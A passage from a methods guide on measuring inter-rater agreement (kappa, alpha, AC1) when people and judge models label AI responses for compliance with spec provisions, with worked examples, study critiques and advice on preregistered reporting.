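A provision can have a low kappa because its wording is unclear, but also because models rarely violate it, which lowers kappa through the prevalence effect. A team that sorts provisions by kappa to decide which to rewrite may therefore start with some whose wording is already clear.

Small samples also make some provisions' kappa estimates extreme. Suppose all 225 clauses in Model Spec Evals had a true kappa of 0.4 and a violation rate of 10%, and two raters labeled 100 independent responses for each clause. The standard error would be about 0.15, so sampling error alone would spread the estimates from near 0 to near 0.8 and determine how the clauses ranked.

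To separate the effect of a provision's wording from the effect of how rarely it is violated, the team can compare provisions with similar violation rates, or have raters label a set of responses for each provision, with the same share of suspected violations in every set. The second option works only if the violations are about equally obvious in every set. Ranking the provisions again in each bootstrap resample shows how stable the order is. *What Proves You Wrong* found the same order of models in all 10,000 resamples, but a ranking of provisions with few violations will rarely be that stable.

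To compare two provisions, the team should calculate an interval for the difference between their kappas. Checking whether their separate intervals overlap is too strict. For example, kappas of 0.30 and 0.60 with standard errors of 0.10 have overlapping 95% intervals, but if the estimates are independent, the interval for the difference is 0.02 to 0.58, which excludes zero. *LLMs as survey respondents* (2026) resamples the same respondents for both kappas when the two groups are the same, and resamples each group separately when they differ. A study of provisions can do the same with responses or prompts.

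Making many comparisons increases the risk of false findings. Comparing each of 225 clauses with a fixed standard at the 5% level would flag about 11 by chance, even if all of them met it exactly. Comparing the clauses with each other could involve up to 25,200 pairs. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. For 225 comparisons, this makes each interval 1.9 times as wide, so keeping the original width would take about 3.5 times as many responses. The wider intervals also need far more resamples, because 10,000 would leave only about one result beyond each end.

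Holm's method gives the same protection and finds at least as many differences. It compares the smallest p-value with 5% divided by the number of comparisons, the next with 5% divided by one fewer, and so on until a p-value exceeds its threshold. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) used it for a family of 12 tests.

The correction should cover every comparison the team considered, including those it didn't report. In the table from Hamdi and colleagues, the largest gap is between unverified changes (0.880) and ineffective assertions (0.551). If the two estimates are treated as independent, this gap is between 2.2 and 4.0 standard errors, depending on how the votes were divided in the disputed cases. Because it is the largest of 15 possible gaps, the Bonferroni threshold is 2.9, rather than the 1.96 that would apply to a single comparison chosen in advance. We therefore can't tell from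 the published figures whether the judges really agreed less about ineffective assertions than about unverified changes.

If the ranking only decides which provisions someone will reread first, a false alarm does little harm. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is then more suitable than methods that limit the chance of any false finding, because it limits the expected share of false findings on the list.

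## Agreement when the raters are language models

The formulas for kappa, alpha and AC1 work the same way for judge models as for people, but the results are harder to interpret. People who label separately usually provide independent evidence, but two runs of one model do not, and two models trained on similar data may have learned the same mistakes. A single judge model can also label every response in a study, so one misreading can affect the whole result.

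### Repeated runs of one judge

Many judge models sample their answers at random, so the same prompt can produce different verdicts. Agreement between runs measures how consistent the judge is. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) asked three models, three times each, whether summaries were consistent with the articles they summarized. Krippendorff's alpha between runs was 0.33 for Llama 3.1, 0.63 for a small version of DeepSeek-R1 and 0.79 for Qwen 3.

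Taking the majority verdict of the three runs raised balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on consistent and on inconsistent summaries, by only 1.2 to 2.5 percentage points. Llama 3.1 still reached only 61%, when guessing would give 50%. A majority verdict doesn't correct a mistake that the judge makes in most runs, and neither does the median of five scores used in Model Spec Evals.

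Judges can also give the same verdict repeatedly while changing their reasons for it. In *The Stability Trap*, Shergadwala (2026) had four judge models check 320 generated personnel documents against lists of instructions, 90 times per document, with random sampling set to the minimum. The judges repeated their verdicts more than 99% of the time. But when checking a 200-word limit, they cited so many different word counts that the most common one appeared in only 19% of runs on average. A judge that always passes a document but reports a new count each time has not measured its length. Shergadwala sensibly recommends using ordinary code for such checks.

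Counting repeated runs of the same judge as separate raters inflates agreement. Suppose two judges flag responses equally often, and each labels every response three times. Kappa is 0.95 between runs of the same judge and 0.40 between runs of different judges. Fleiss' kappa for all six sets of labels would be 0.62, because 6 of the 15 pairs compare a judge with itself. A study should combine each judge's runs into one label per response before measuring agreement between judges, and report each judge's consistency across runs separately.

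### How shared errors raise agreement

Different models can also make the same mistakes. In the next table, two judges label 1,000 responses, of which 100 are violations. Each judge catches 70 of the violations and wrongly flags 30 compliant responses. The columns differ only in how many errors the judges share. In the second column, each judge shares 20 of its 30 misses and 20 of its 30 false flags with the other.

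| | Independent errors | Mostly shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 50 | 80 |
| Only one flags | 100 | 40 |
| Neither flags | 850 | 880 |
| Accuracy of each judge | 94% | 94% |
| Raw agreement | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| **Cohen's kappa** | **0.44** | **0.78** |
| **AC1** | **0.88** | **0.95** |
| Joint flags that are wrong | 2% | 25% |

Every coefficient is higher when the judges share errors, although neither judge is more accurate. The last row matters most to a team that treats a flag from both judges as confirmed. With independent errors, 1 of the 50 joint flags is wrong, compared with 20 of 80 when errors are shared.

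### Measurements of shared errors

To measure shared errors, researchers need trusted labels that show where each judge was wrong, so they can correlate the judges' errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven companies on whether one sentence follows from, contradicts or is neutral toward another. Each of three datasets supplied 1,000 questions with labels from 100 people, and Kohli treated the majority label as correct. On the main dataset, the correlation between two judges' errors averaged 0.39.

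The adjustment used earlier for several responses to one prompt converts this into an effective number of independent judges:

$$\frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.2$$

The nine judges all agreed on 319 questions, and they were wrong on 29 of them (9.1%). Independent judges with the same accuracy would almost never all choose the same wrong answer.

Some of the correlation could arise because certain questions are hard or ambiguous. A third of the questions came from those that divided people most, so a judge could be counted as wrong for siding with a large minority. Yet on the 179 questions where at least 80% of people agreed, the effective number of independent votes was still only 2.7. Kohli also estimates that a panel of people would be worth four to six independent votes, but this comparison is weaker because the panel was simulated. The simulated people's labels were drawn independently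 from each question's pooled answers, so they could not reflect a shared background or habit of mind.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured shared errors on preference labels, where the judge picks the better of two responses. Their main panel consisted of five open-weight models, each with two different prompts. On 1,133 pairs of responses, the average error correlation was 0.21, which makes the ten judges worth about 3.5 independent ones. They then compared several panels on the same 400 pairs:

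| Panel | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Effective number | Accuracy of majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| 3 Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| All 11 | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The most accurate judges shared the most errors, even though they came from three different companies. They were wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent. For two equally accurate judges who pick each side half the time, these figures imply a kappa of about 0.87, compared with 0.71 with independent errors, so the shared errors alone raise kappa by about 0.16.

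The effective number measures how much independent evidence a panel provides, but it is a poor guide to which panel to use. The panel of 11 had more than twice the effective number of the GPT, Claude and Grok panel, but its majority was less accurate. Choosing judges from different companies doesn't guarantee independence. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.42 between frontier models from different companies and 0.40 between Gemini models, and Kohli's three most correlated pairs each combined models from different companies. The three judges that labeled responses against the whole Model Spec also came from different companies, so even their unanimous verdicts may contain shared errors.

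Neither study used compliance labels, and the correlation between judges' errors could be higher or lower for a particular provision. A team can measure it with its own trusted labels, but only if the judges make enough errors on the labeled responses.

A judge can also share errors with the model it is grading. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), judge models overestimated the accuracy of weaker models because they marked wrong answers as correct when they would have given the same answers. The effect was especially strong for models from the judge's own company. If a model breaks a provision because it misinterprets it, a related judge may misinterpret the provision the same way and pass the response.

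### Consistent judges that are wrong

In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) report the largest comparison of judge models with human and other reference labels. They collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 judges, from nine providers, on three benchmarks. The judges labeled pairs of responses for preference or correctness, not compliance, so the agreement values don't apply to judging compliance with a provision.

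On MT-Bench, a set of 2,391 comparisons labeled by people, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest kappa of the 21 judges. It matched the human label 84.9% of the time, but its kappa was only 0.51. Across all the judges, kappa on a 100-point scale was 34 to 41 points lower than the percentage of matches.

Chance agreement can't fully explain this gap, although Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to it. MT-Bench has three labels (first response better, second better or tie). If all three were equally common, 84.9% raw agreement would give a kappa of about 0.77. When calculating the percentage, Norman and colleagues left out comparisons that people had labeled ties, but they apparently included them when calculating kappa, so much of the gap probably comes from disagreements about ties. A study should calculate raw agreement and kappa from the same table so that readers can see the effect of the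 chance correction.

Their contrast between consistency and validity is more useful. They ran the judges several times on the same comparisons and also swapped the order of the two responses, which should not change the verdict. Qwen 3 8B was the most consistent judge on MT-Bench, with an alpha of 0.992 between runs, but swapping the order changed its verdict in 19% of comparisons. On JudgeBench, a harder benchmark with objectively correct answers, swapping changed its verdict in 37% of comparisons, and its kappa was only 0.29. Gemini 2.5 Flash was also highly consistent but strongly preferred one position.

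A judge that always chose the first response would have perfect consistency but no validity, because its verdicts would not measure quality. The swap test can expose such a judge, but passing it doesn't prove validity, since a judge could choose the wrong response in both orders.

A judge's results on one benchmark also poorly predict its results on another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench. A team therefore needs to test its judge on the provision it plans to grade.

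### One rule in several wordings

When a judge labels a single response, a team has no order to swap but can reword the rule without changing its meaning. Han and Kim did this in *Same Rule, Different Verdicts* (2026) with 12 rules for emotional-support conversations. They wrote each rule in four forms, in both Korean and English: a plain requirement, a negated sentence with the same meaning, a version with a condition, and a version with an exception equivalent to that condition.

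Six low-cost models from three companies applied the rules to 60 real conversations, translated into Korean, and to 144 short constructed cases. The possible verdicts were met, violated and not applicable. The average Cohen's kappa between models from different companies was 0.687 with Korean rules and 0.745 with English ones, a difference of 0.058 with an interval from 0.045 to 0.072. The wording of the rule often mattered more than the language:

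| Form of the rule | Conversations, Korean rule | Conversations, English rule | Constructed cases, Korean rule | Constructed cases, English rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requirement | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| Negated | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.51 | 0.78 |
| With a condition | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| With an exception | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.73 |

In one case, the Korean rule said that "the counselor does not finish the final turn without summarizing". Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly noted that the counselor had summarized, but wrongly labeled the rule violated. It gave the right verdict for the plain Korean version and for both English versions.

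Comparing two equivalent wordings can reveal errors without human labels. With Korean rules, a model gave different verdicts to the plain and negated versions 14.1% of the time. If the two versions mean the same thing, at least one verdict in each of those pairs is wrong, so at least 7% of all the verdicts are wrong. Random variation accounts for only part of these differences, since Fleiss' kappa between repeated runs was 0.85 or higher for five of the six models.

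The study's main weakness is that the wordings may not be equivalent. Claude drafted all the rules and examples, and models rather than people checked the translations. Two of the judges were also Claude models, though leaving them out widened the gap between the languages to 0.085. The study has no human labels, so it can't show whether the negated rules would confuse people just as much.

A low kappa between judges may reflect the grammar of a provision rather than the idea behind it. A tester can easily check this by restating a double negative as a plain requirement and running the judges again before concluding that the provision itself is vague.

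### Comparing judges with people

A common benchmark for a judge is the agreement between two people on the same responses. No fixed value of kappa shows that a judge is good enough, because people also disagree about some provisions. *EUDAIMONIA* made this comparison for its judge, Claude Opus 4.6, on 90 responses that had each been labeled by two of six annotators. The judge disagreed with an annotator in 24 of 180 comparisons (kappa 0.71), while the paired annotators disagreed with each other on 10 of the 90 responses (kappa 0.76).

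Replacing one annotator with the judge would have changed disagreement only slightly on this material. But 90 responses are too few to show that the judge is as good as a person. The variance formula for two raters gives an interval of roughly 0.62 to 0.90 around the human kappa alone. Kappa also varied widely across the three pairs of people, from 0.63 to 0.93, and each pair rated only 30 responses.

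A second study in *EUDAIMONIA*, with 20 new responses for each of nine requirements, was less favorable to the judges:

| Kappa | First study, 90 responses | Second study, 180 responses |
|---|---|---|
| Between two people | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 with people | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro with people | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| GPT-5.4 with people | 0.60 | 0.44 |

Agreement also varied widely between requirements, which the pooled figures don't show. On flattery, two people agreed on 90% of responses, but Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with them only 70% of the time, and the other two judges did so 65% of the time. On artificially human speech, such as fake hesitations, Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with people more often (82.5%) than they agreed with each other (75%). With 20 responses per requirement, these differences are only hints about where the judge needs checking.

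The annotators were also members of the research group, and the team had revised its grading instructions until Claude Opus 4.6's verdicts matched the team's own reading. Both could make agreement higher than it would be with outside raters, and the revisions favor Claude over the other judges.

A judge that matches people on kappa may still not be a safe replacement for them. If the people agree poorly, as in SpecEval, matching them is easy. People in a large pool also make different mistakes, which partly cancel out in an average. A single judge repeats the same mistake across responses, which can shift the reported violation rate no matter how many responses it labels.

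*EUDAIMONIA* shows how large such shifts can be. Its three judges each gave nearly 90,000 verdicts on the same responses. They ranked the tested models in almost the same order, with rank correlations of at least 0.96. But every tested model's violation rate was 2 to 13 percentage points higher when GPT-5.4 was the judge than when Claude Opus 4.6 was. On tactics that prolong a conversation, GPT-5.4 flagged 79% of responses and Claude Opus 4.6 flagged 49%.

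### Detection and false-alarm rates

Kappa doesn't show whether a judge's errors are missed violations or false alarms. A team that uses a judge to find violations needs to know its detection rate, which is the share of real violations it flags, and its false-alarm rate, which is the share of compliant responses it flags. The team can calculate both by comparing the judge's labels with adjudicated labels, which are final labels where another person has settled any disagreements between the first raters.

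The next table compares two invented judges on 1,000 responses with 100 adjudicated violations:

| | Lenient judge | Strict judge |
|---|---|---|
| Violations flagged | 50 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Compliant responses flagged | 0 of 900 | 90 of 900 |
| **Cohen's kappa with adjudicated labels** | **0.64** | **0.64** |
| **Detection rate** | **50%** | **100%** |
| **False-alarm rate** | **0%** | **10%** |
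| Flags that are correct | 100% | 53% |
| Reported violation rate | 5% | 19% |

The two judges have the same kappa but suit different jobs. The strict judge would work well as a screen before human review, because people would read 190 responses instead of 1,000 and still see every violation. The lenient judge would be better for publishing individual violations, since all its flags are correct. Neither judge's flag rate matches the true violation rate of 10%.

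The two judges' kappas are equal only because 10% of the responses are violations. If 2% were violations and each judge kept the same detection and false-alarm rates, kappa would be 0.66 for the lenient judge and 0.26 for the strict one. Detection and false-alarm rates depend less directly on how common violations are, but they can still change if the violations become subtler or more obvious.

Knowing both rates also lets a team correct the violation rate that a judge reports:

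$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{reported rate} - \text{false-alarm rate}}{\text{detection rate} - \text{false-alarm rate}}$$

For the strict judge, this gives (0.19 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10) = 0.10, and for the lenient judge 0.05 / 0.50 = 0.10. The correction works only if the two rates hold for the responses being judged. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* recommends calibrating each pair of judge and tested model separately, because a judge may miss more violations by models that resemble it.

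The detection rate is hard to estimate when violations are rare. If a judge catches 10 of 20 adjudicated violations, the 95% interval runs from about 27% to 73%, no matter how many compliant responses the study includes. The team must also adjudicate a random sample of the responses the judge passed. If the team checked only the responses the lenient judge flagged, that judge would look perfect, even though 50 of the 950 responses it passed are violations. A random sample of 100 passed responses would contain about five violations.

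## Choosing a coefficient in advance and reporting the result

For the same 100 pairs of labels, raters A and B have a Cohen's kappa of 0.23, a Brennan-Prediger coefficient of 0.80 and an AC1 of 0.885. A team that calculates all three before choosing one can describe the raters' agreement as weak or excellent. The team can choose the highest in good faith, because each coefficient has published arguments in its favor.

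*A validation study of the 30-day questionnaire*, which checked data from a Norwegian register of tonsil operations, relied on AC1 and raw agreement where kappa and AC1 differed. If a complication is rare, AC1 will be the higher of the two, so this rule can only make agreement look better. Setting the rule in advance wouldn't fix this, because when violations are rare, AC1 is high even for random flags.

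Deciding afterwards whether to drop skipped responses or whether to give partial credit can inflate agreement in the same way. Three such yes-or-no choices allow eight analyses of the same labels.

Revising a judge model against the same labels later used to test it also inflates agreement. Suppose a team tries ten versions of a judge's prompt on 200 responses, of which 10% are violations, and every version has a true kappa of 0.60. If the sampling errors were independent, the best version would score about 0.75 on average. The inflation would be smaller in practice because all ten versions label the same responses, but the best score would still be too high.

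### The decisions in order

1. **State what the labels are for.** A team may want to publish a violation rate, act on individual flags, find unclear wording or replace human raters with a judge model. Acting on individual flags requires raters to agree about which responses are violations. A violation rate can tolerate more random disagreement, but not a consistent difference in strictness.

2. **Fix the labels, the raters and the unit.** Decide whether "ambiguous" is a separate label, whether the raters are particular people or a sample from a pool, and how many responses each prompt will contribute. Decide also what happens to skipped responses and who settles disputes.

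3. **Choose one main coefficient.** It should answer the question from the first step. For graded scores, choose the distance function at the same time.

4. **Set a threshold and a sample size.** The threshold can come from the decision itself. Suppose a team will block a response on one rater's flag, and wants a second rater to confirm at least three flags in four. At a violation rate of 7%, that requires a kappa of (0.75 − 0.07)/(1 − 0.07) = 0.73. The sample must be large enough for the confidence interval to separate acceptable from unacceptable agreement.

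5. **Collect the labels independently.** Raters should not see each other's labels or the judge's verdicts. If the team has already tuned a judge on some labels, it needs new ones for the test.

6. **Report the planned result first, whatever it is.** Other coefficients can follow, along with any departures from the plan. Publishing the labels, with one row per response, lets readers calculate whichever coefficient they prefer.

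The table covers the third step for the most common situations:

| Situation | Main coefficient | What to report beside it |
|---|---|---|
| Two fixed raters who will both label every response | Cohen's kappa | Each rater's violation rate |
| Interchangeable panel, same number of labels per response | Fleiss' kappa | The number of responses with each vote count |
| Missing labels | Krippendorff's alpha | How many labels are missing, and why |
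| Graded scores | Krippendorff's alpha with a distance function | Alpha after converting scores to compliance labels |
| Very rare violations | The kappa or alpha that suits the raters | Violation-specific agreement and the counts behind it |

AC1 is not the main coefficient in any row, because developers usually need to know whether raters recognize the same violations. As a secondary figure, it can help readers compare studies that report it.

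Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025), in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, match coefficients to the type of data and the number of raters. They also suggest reporting two or more coefficients, which should support the same conclusion. This works well when both labels are common. But for A and B, kappa and AC1 support opposite conclusions, and a reader needs the four cells of the table to understand why.

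Researchers should also use the same coefficient for any two figures they want readers to compare. Huotala, Kuutila and Mäntylä (2026), in *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?*, tested how well language models choose papers for literature reviews. The models agreed with each other at a mean AC1 of 0.830, while newer models' decisions had a mean correlation of 0.365 with the reference decisions. Readers can't tell from these two figures whether the models agreed more with each other than with the reference. If the models and the reference each accepted 10% of papers, for example, a correlation of 0.365 would correspond to an AC1 of 0.86, which is higher than 0.830.

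### Verbal scales

Many studies interpret their results with Landis and Koch's verbal scale, which has six bands. Agreement is "almost perfect" if kappa is above 0.80, "substantial" if it is above 0.60, "moderate" above 0.40 and "fair" above 0.20. A kappa between 0 and 0.20 is "slight", and a negative one is "poor".

According to Honda and Ohyama, Landis and Koch acknowledged that these bands were arbitrary but still recommended them as a useful guideline. *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* gives a better principle, that how much agreement counts as good depends on the assessment's purpose. The same word can also describe raters who confirm each other's flags at quite different rates. At a "moderate" kappa of 0.50, a second rater confirms 75% of flags when half the labels are violations, but only about 54% when 7% are.

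The scale doesn't carry over to AC1, because random labeling doesn't give an AC1 of 0 unless the labels are evenly split. For two equally strict raters and two labels, the next table gives the AC1 of random flags and the AC1 that corresponds to a kappa of 0.60:

| Violation rate | AC1 of random flags | AC1 equivalent to a kappa of 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.00 | 0.60 |
| 30% | 0.28 | 0.71 |
| 20% | 0.53 | 0.81 |
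| 10% | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| 7% | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| 2% | 0.96 | 0.98 |

The Norwegian study nevertheless applied the same bands to kappa and AC1, which Geijer and colleagues consider inappropriate. By contrast, *Inter-rater reliability of stress signatures in exfoliated primary dentition*, a study of growth marks in baby teeth, notes that nobody has yet created thresholds for AC1 and therefore also reports Light's kappa.

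A fixed threshold of 0.60 on AC1 has the same weakness. If two equally strict raters each flag fewer than about 15% of responses, their AC1 can't fall below 0.60, even if they never flag the same response. Random flagging meets the threshold at violation rates up to about 17%. A team that prefers AC1 should therefore set its threshold relative to the AC1 that random flagging would produce at the observed violation rate.

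### A judge frozen before the human labels

The benchmark *TenetBench* shows the value of deciding in advance and the difficulty of setting a meaningful threshold. It tests whether language models will help professionals such as notaries, doctors and accountants breach their professional codes of ethics. Each request that conflicts with a clause of a code has a harmless counterpart in the same scenario. A judge model reads the clause, scenario, request and answer, and records whether the answer carries out the requested action, whether its content violates the clause, and whether it refuses or warns.

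The researchers froze the judge's model, prompt and input fields before they had any human labels. They also chose AC1 in advance and required it to be at least 0.60, with a target of 0.80 for the violation question and 0.70 for the other two. They planned the number of labels so that each interval would extend no more than 0.05 on either side of the estimate, after correcting for the three questions. Before freezing the judge, they tested it only on 11 constructed violations, and it cleared none of them in 110 verdicts.

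Three specialists then labeled 1,860 answers without seeing the judge's verdicts, and an adjudicator decided the cases they left unresolved. The last column below gives the AC1 that random labels assigned at the same rates would have had. It can be calculated from the published coefficients and the number of possible labels, which was four for each question.

| Question | AC1 | Cohen's kappa | AC1 of random labels |
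|---|---|---|---|
| **1,200 answers to conflicting requests** | | | |
| Carries out the action | 0.894 | 0.726 | 0.61 |
| Violates the clause | 0.915 | 0.839 | 0.47 |
| Refuses or warns | 0.926 | 0.880 | 0.38 |
| **660 answers to harmless requests** | | | |
| Carries out the action | 0.980 | 0.545 | 0.96 |
| Violates the clause | 0.916 | 0.663 | 0.75 |
| Refuses or warns | 0.977 | 0.695 | 0.92 |

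The required AC1 of 0.60 applied to the three questions about conflicting requests and to refusals of harmless requests. Random labels would have passed on two of those four comparisons because, as the researchers disclose, they took the thresholds from kappa values in two earlier benchmarks without recalculating them for AC1. On violations in conflicting requests, an AC1 of 0.60 is equivalent to a kappa of only about 0.25, and the target of 0.80 is equivalent to a kappa of about 0.62.

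The judge scored well above these thresholds. Its kappa of 0.839 on violations is strong evidence that its verdicts usually match the adjudicated labels. Choosing AC1 in advance prevented the researchers from picking a flattering coefficient later, but it didn't make the 0.60 threshold a meaningful test.

The coefficients differ most on whether answers to harmless requests carry out the requested action, where AC1 is 0.980 and kappa is 0.545. The published figures imply that the judge's label and the adjudicated label differed on 13 of the 660 answers. If only two of the four labels were in use, both labels were the rarer one for about eight answers. When either was the rarer label, the other would then have matched it about 55% of the time.

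The specialists agreed with each other less than the judge agreed with the adjudicated label. On the violation question, the three pairs of specialists had AC1 values of 0.731, 0.807 and 0.840, and all three specialists gave the same label to 75% of answers. An adjudicated label contains less random error than one person's label, so this difference doesn't show that the judge is better than a specialist. Comparing the judge with each specialist separately would have been a fairer test.

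A study should also choose its rule for settling disputes before labeling, because the rule can change the results. On harmless requests, the violation rate was 13.6% with the adjudicator's labels, but 18.9% if the majority decided and the adjudicator only broke ties. The judge's rate was 12.3%, closer to the adjudicator's, so its agreement with the majority label might well have been lower.

The judge and the specialists both saw two fields describing the ethical tension in each task and how it was meant to threaten the clause, so their ratings were not fully independent. Without these fields, the judge's AC1 on violations fell from 0.915 to 0.872. Some of the agreement may therefore come from this shared hint, but the fields may also contain information that people need to judge the answer properly.

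A later audit found that the judge had not applied a rule about answers that were cut short, and the researchers couldn't correct this without giving up the frozen design. But they had declared eight checks on the benchmark beforehand, so readers can see that three of them missed their thresholds.

### Reporting kappa when labels are skewed

*TenetBench* reports kappa and the Brennan-Prediger coefficient beside AC1, so readers can see how little its threshold required. It even reports a kappa of 0.000 for ratings of task quality, where raw agreement was at least 94.9%. The specialists gave only about 100 ratings other than the most common one, and the pair who agreed least disagreed on about 95 items, so one specialist probably gave nearly all of the rarer ratings. If so, the kappa of 0 correctly shows that the other specialists did not share that person's doubts, while the raw counts show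 that the specialists found almost all the tasks plausible.

*SciIntBench* (Meguimtsop, Pacheco and Acuna, 2026) also reports enough to interpret its kappas. Two judge models decided whether other models had refused to help with scientific misconduct. The judges agreed on 96.3% of 20,548 responses, with a kappa of 0.942. Kappa is lower than that within each of the five ways of phrasing the request. As in the earlier example of pooled provisions, some of the overall agreement comes from differences between the phrasings.

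On harmless requests, the judges agreed 99.0% of the time and had a kappa of 0.82, even though only about 3% of the labels were refusals. So skewed labels don't always produce a low kappa.

Other researchers leave out kappa because they expect skewed labels to distort it. *CompliBench* (Yang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) used three judge models to help build a test of customer-service conversations, and a human expert checked the judges. They matched the expert on 97, 84 and 95 of 100 items. Yang and colleagues report only these percentages because they expected that a few disagreements could greatly reduce kappa.

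The percentages are hard to interpret without the label counts. If the expert gave the rarer label to 16 items, a judge that always gave the more common label would also match the expert on 84. For the judge with 95 matches, kappa would be about 0.5 or lower if the expert gave the rarer label to 5 items, and about 0.84 if the expert gave it to 20. Publishing the four counts from each judge's two-by-two table against the expert would have let readers calculate kappa.

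Leaving out kappa does less harm when a study only needs to confirm the common label. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026) asked two people whether the answers in each of 200 pairs were equivalent. Both said yes for 183 pairs, and they agreed on 92% of all pairs, with an AC1 of 0.918. They must therefore have disagreed on 16 pairs and agreed on a different label for only one. If every disagreement involved the label "equivalent", kappa would be about 0.1 or lower. This study needed equivalent pairs, and the count of 183 shows that it mostly had them, but a kappa that low would be a problem for a study of nonequivalent pairs.

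### A model report

Suppose the team that employed A and B had chosen Cohen's kappa in advance and required a value of at least 0.60. Its report should begin with the design: two raters independently labeled the same 100 responses, each to a different prompt, under the provision against flattering the user. The only labels were "compliant" and "violation", and neither rater skipped a response. The results would follow, with 95% intervals from resampling whole responses:

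| Measure | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Both compliant | 88 | – |
| Only A flags | 5 | – |
| Only B flags | 5 | – |
| Both violation | 2 | – |
| A's violation rate | 7% | 2% to 12% |
| B's violation rate | 7% | 2% to 12% |
| Raw agreement | 0.90 | 0.84 to 0.95 |
| Violation-specific agreement | 0.29 | 0.00 to 0.57 |
| **Cohen's kappa (planned)** | **0.23** | **−0.06 to 0.55** |
| AC1 | 0.885 | 0.80 to 0.95 |
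| AC1 of random flags at these rates | 0.85 | – |

The report should then compare the result with the plan. Kappa and the upper end of its interval are both below the required 0.60, so more labels of the same kind would probably not change the verdict. The interval also includes 0, so the study can't rule out random flagging. AC1 is only slightly above its value for random flags.

Finally, the report should include what the team plans to do. In this case, the team shouldn't act on a single rater's flag under this provision. It could reread the 12 responses that at least one rater flagged, revise the provision's wording if the raters interpreted it differently, and test the revised version on new responses with raters who haven't seen the old one.
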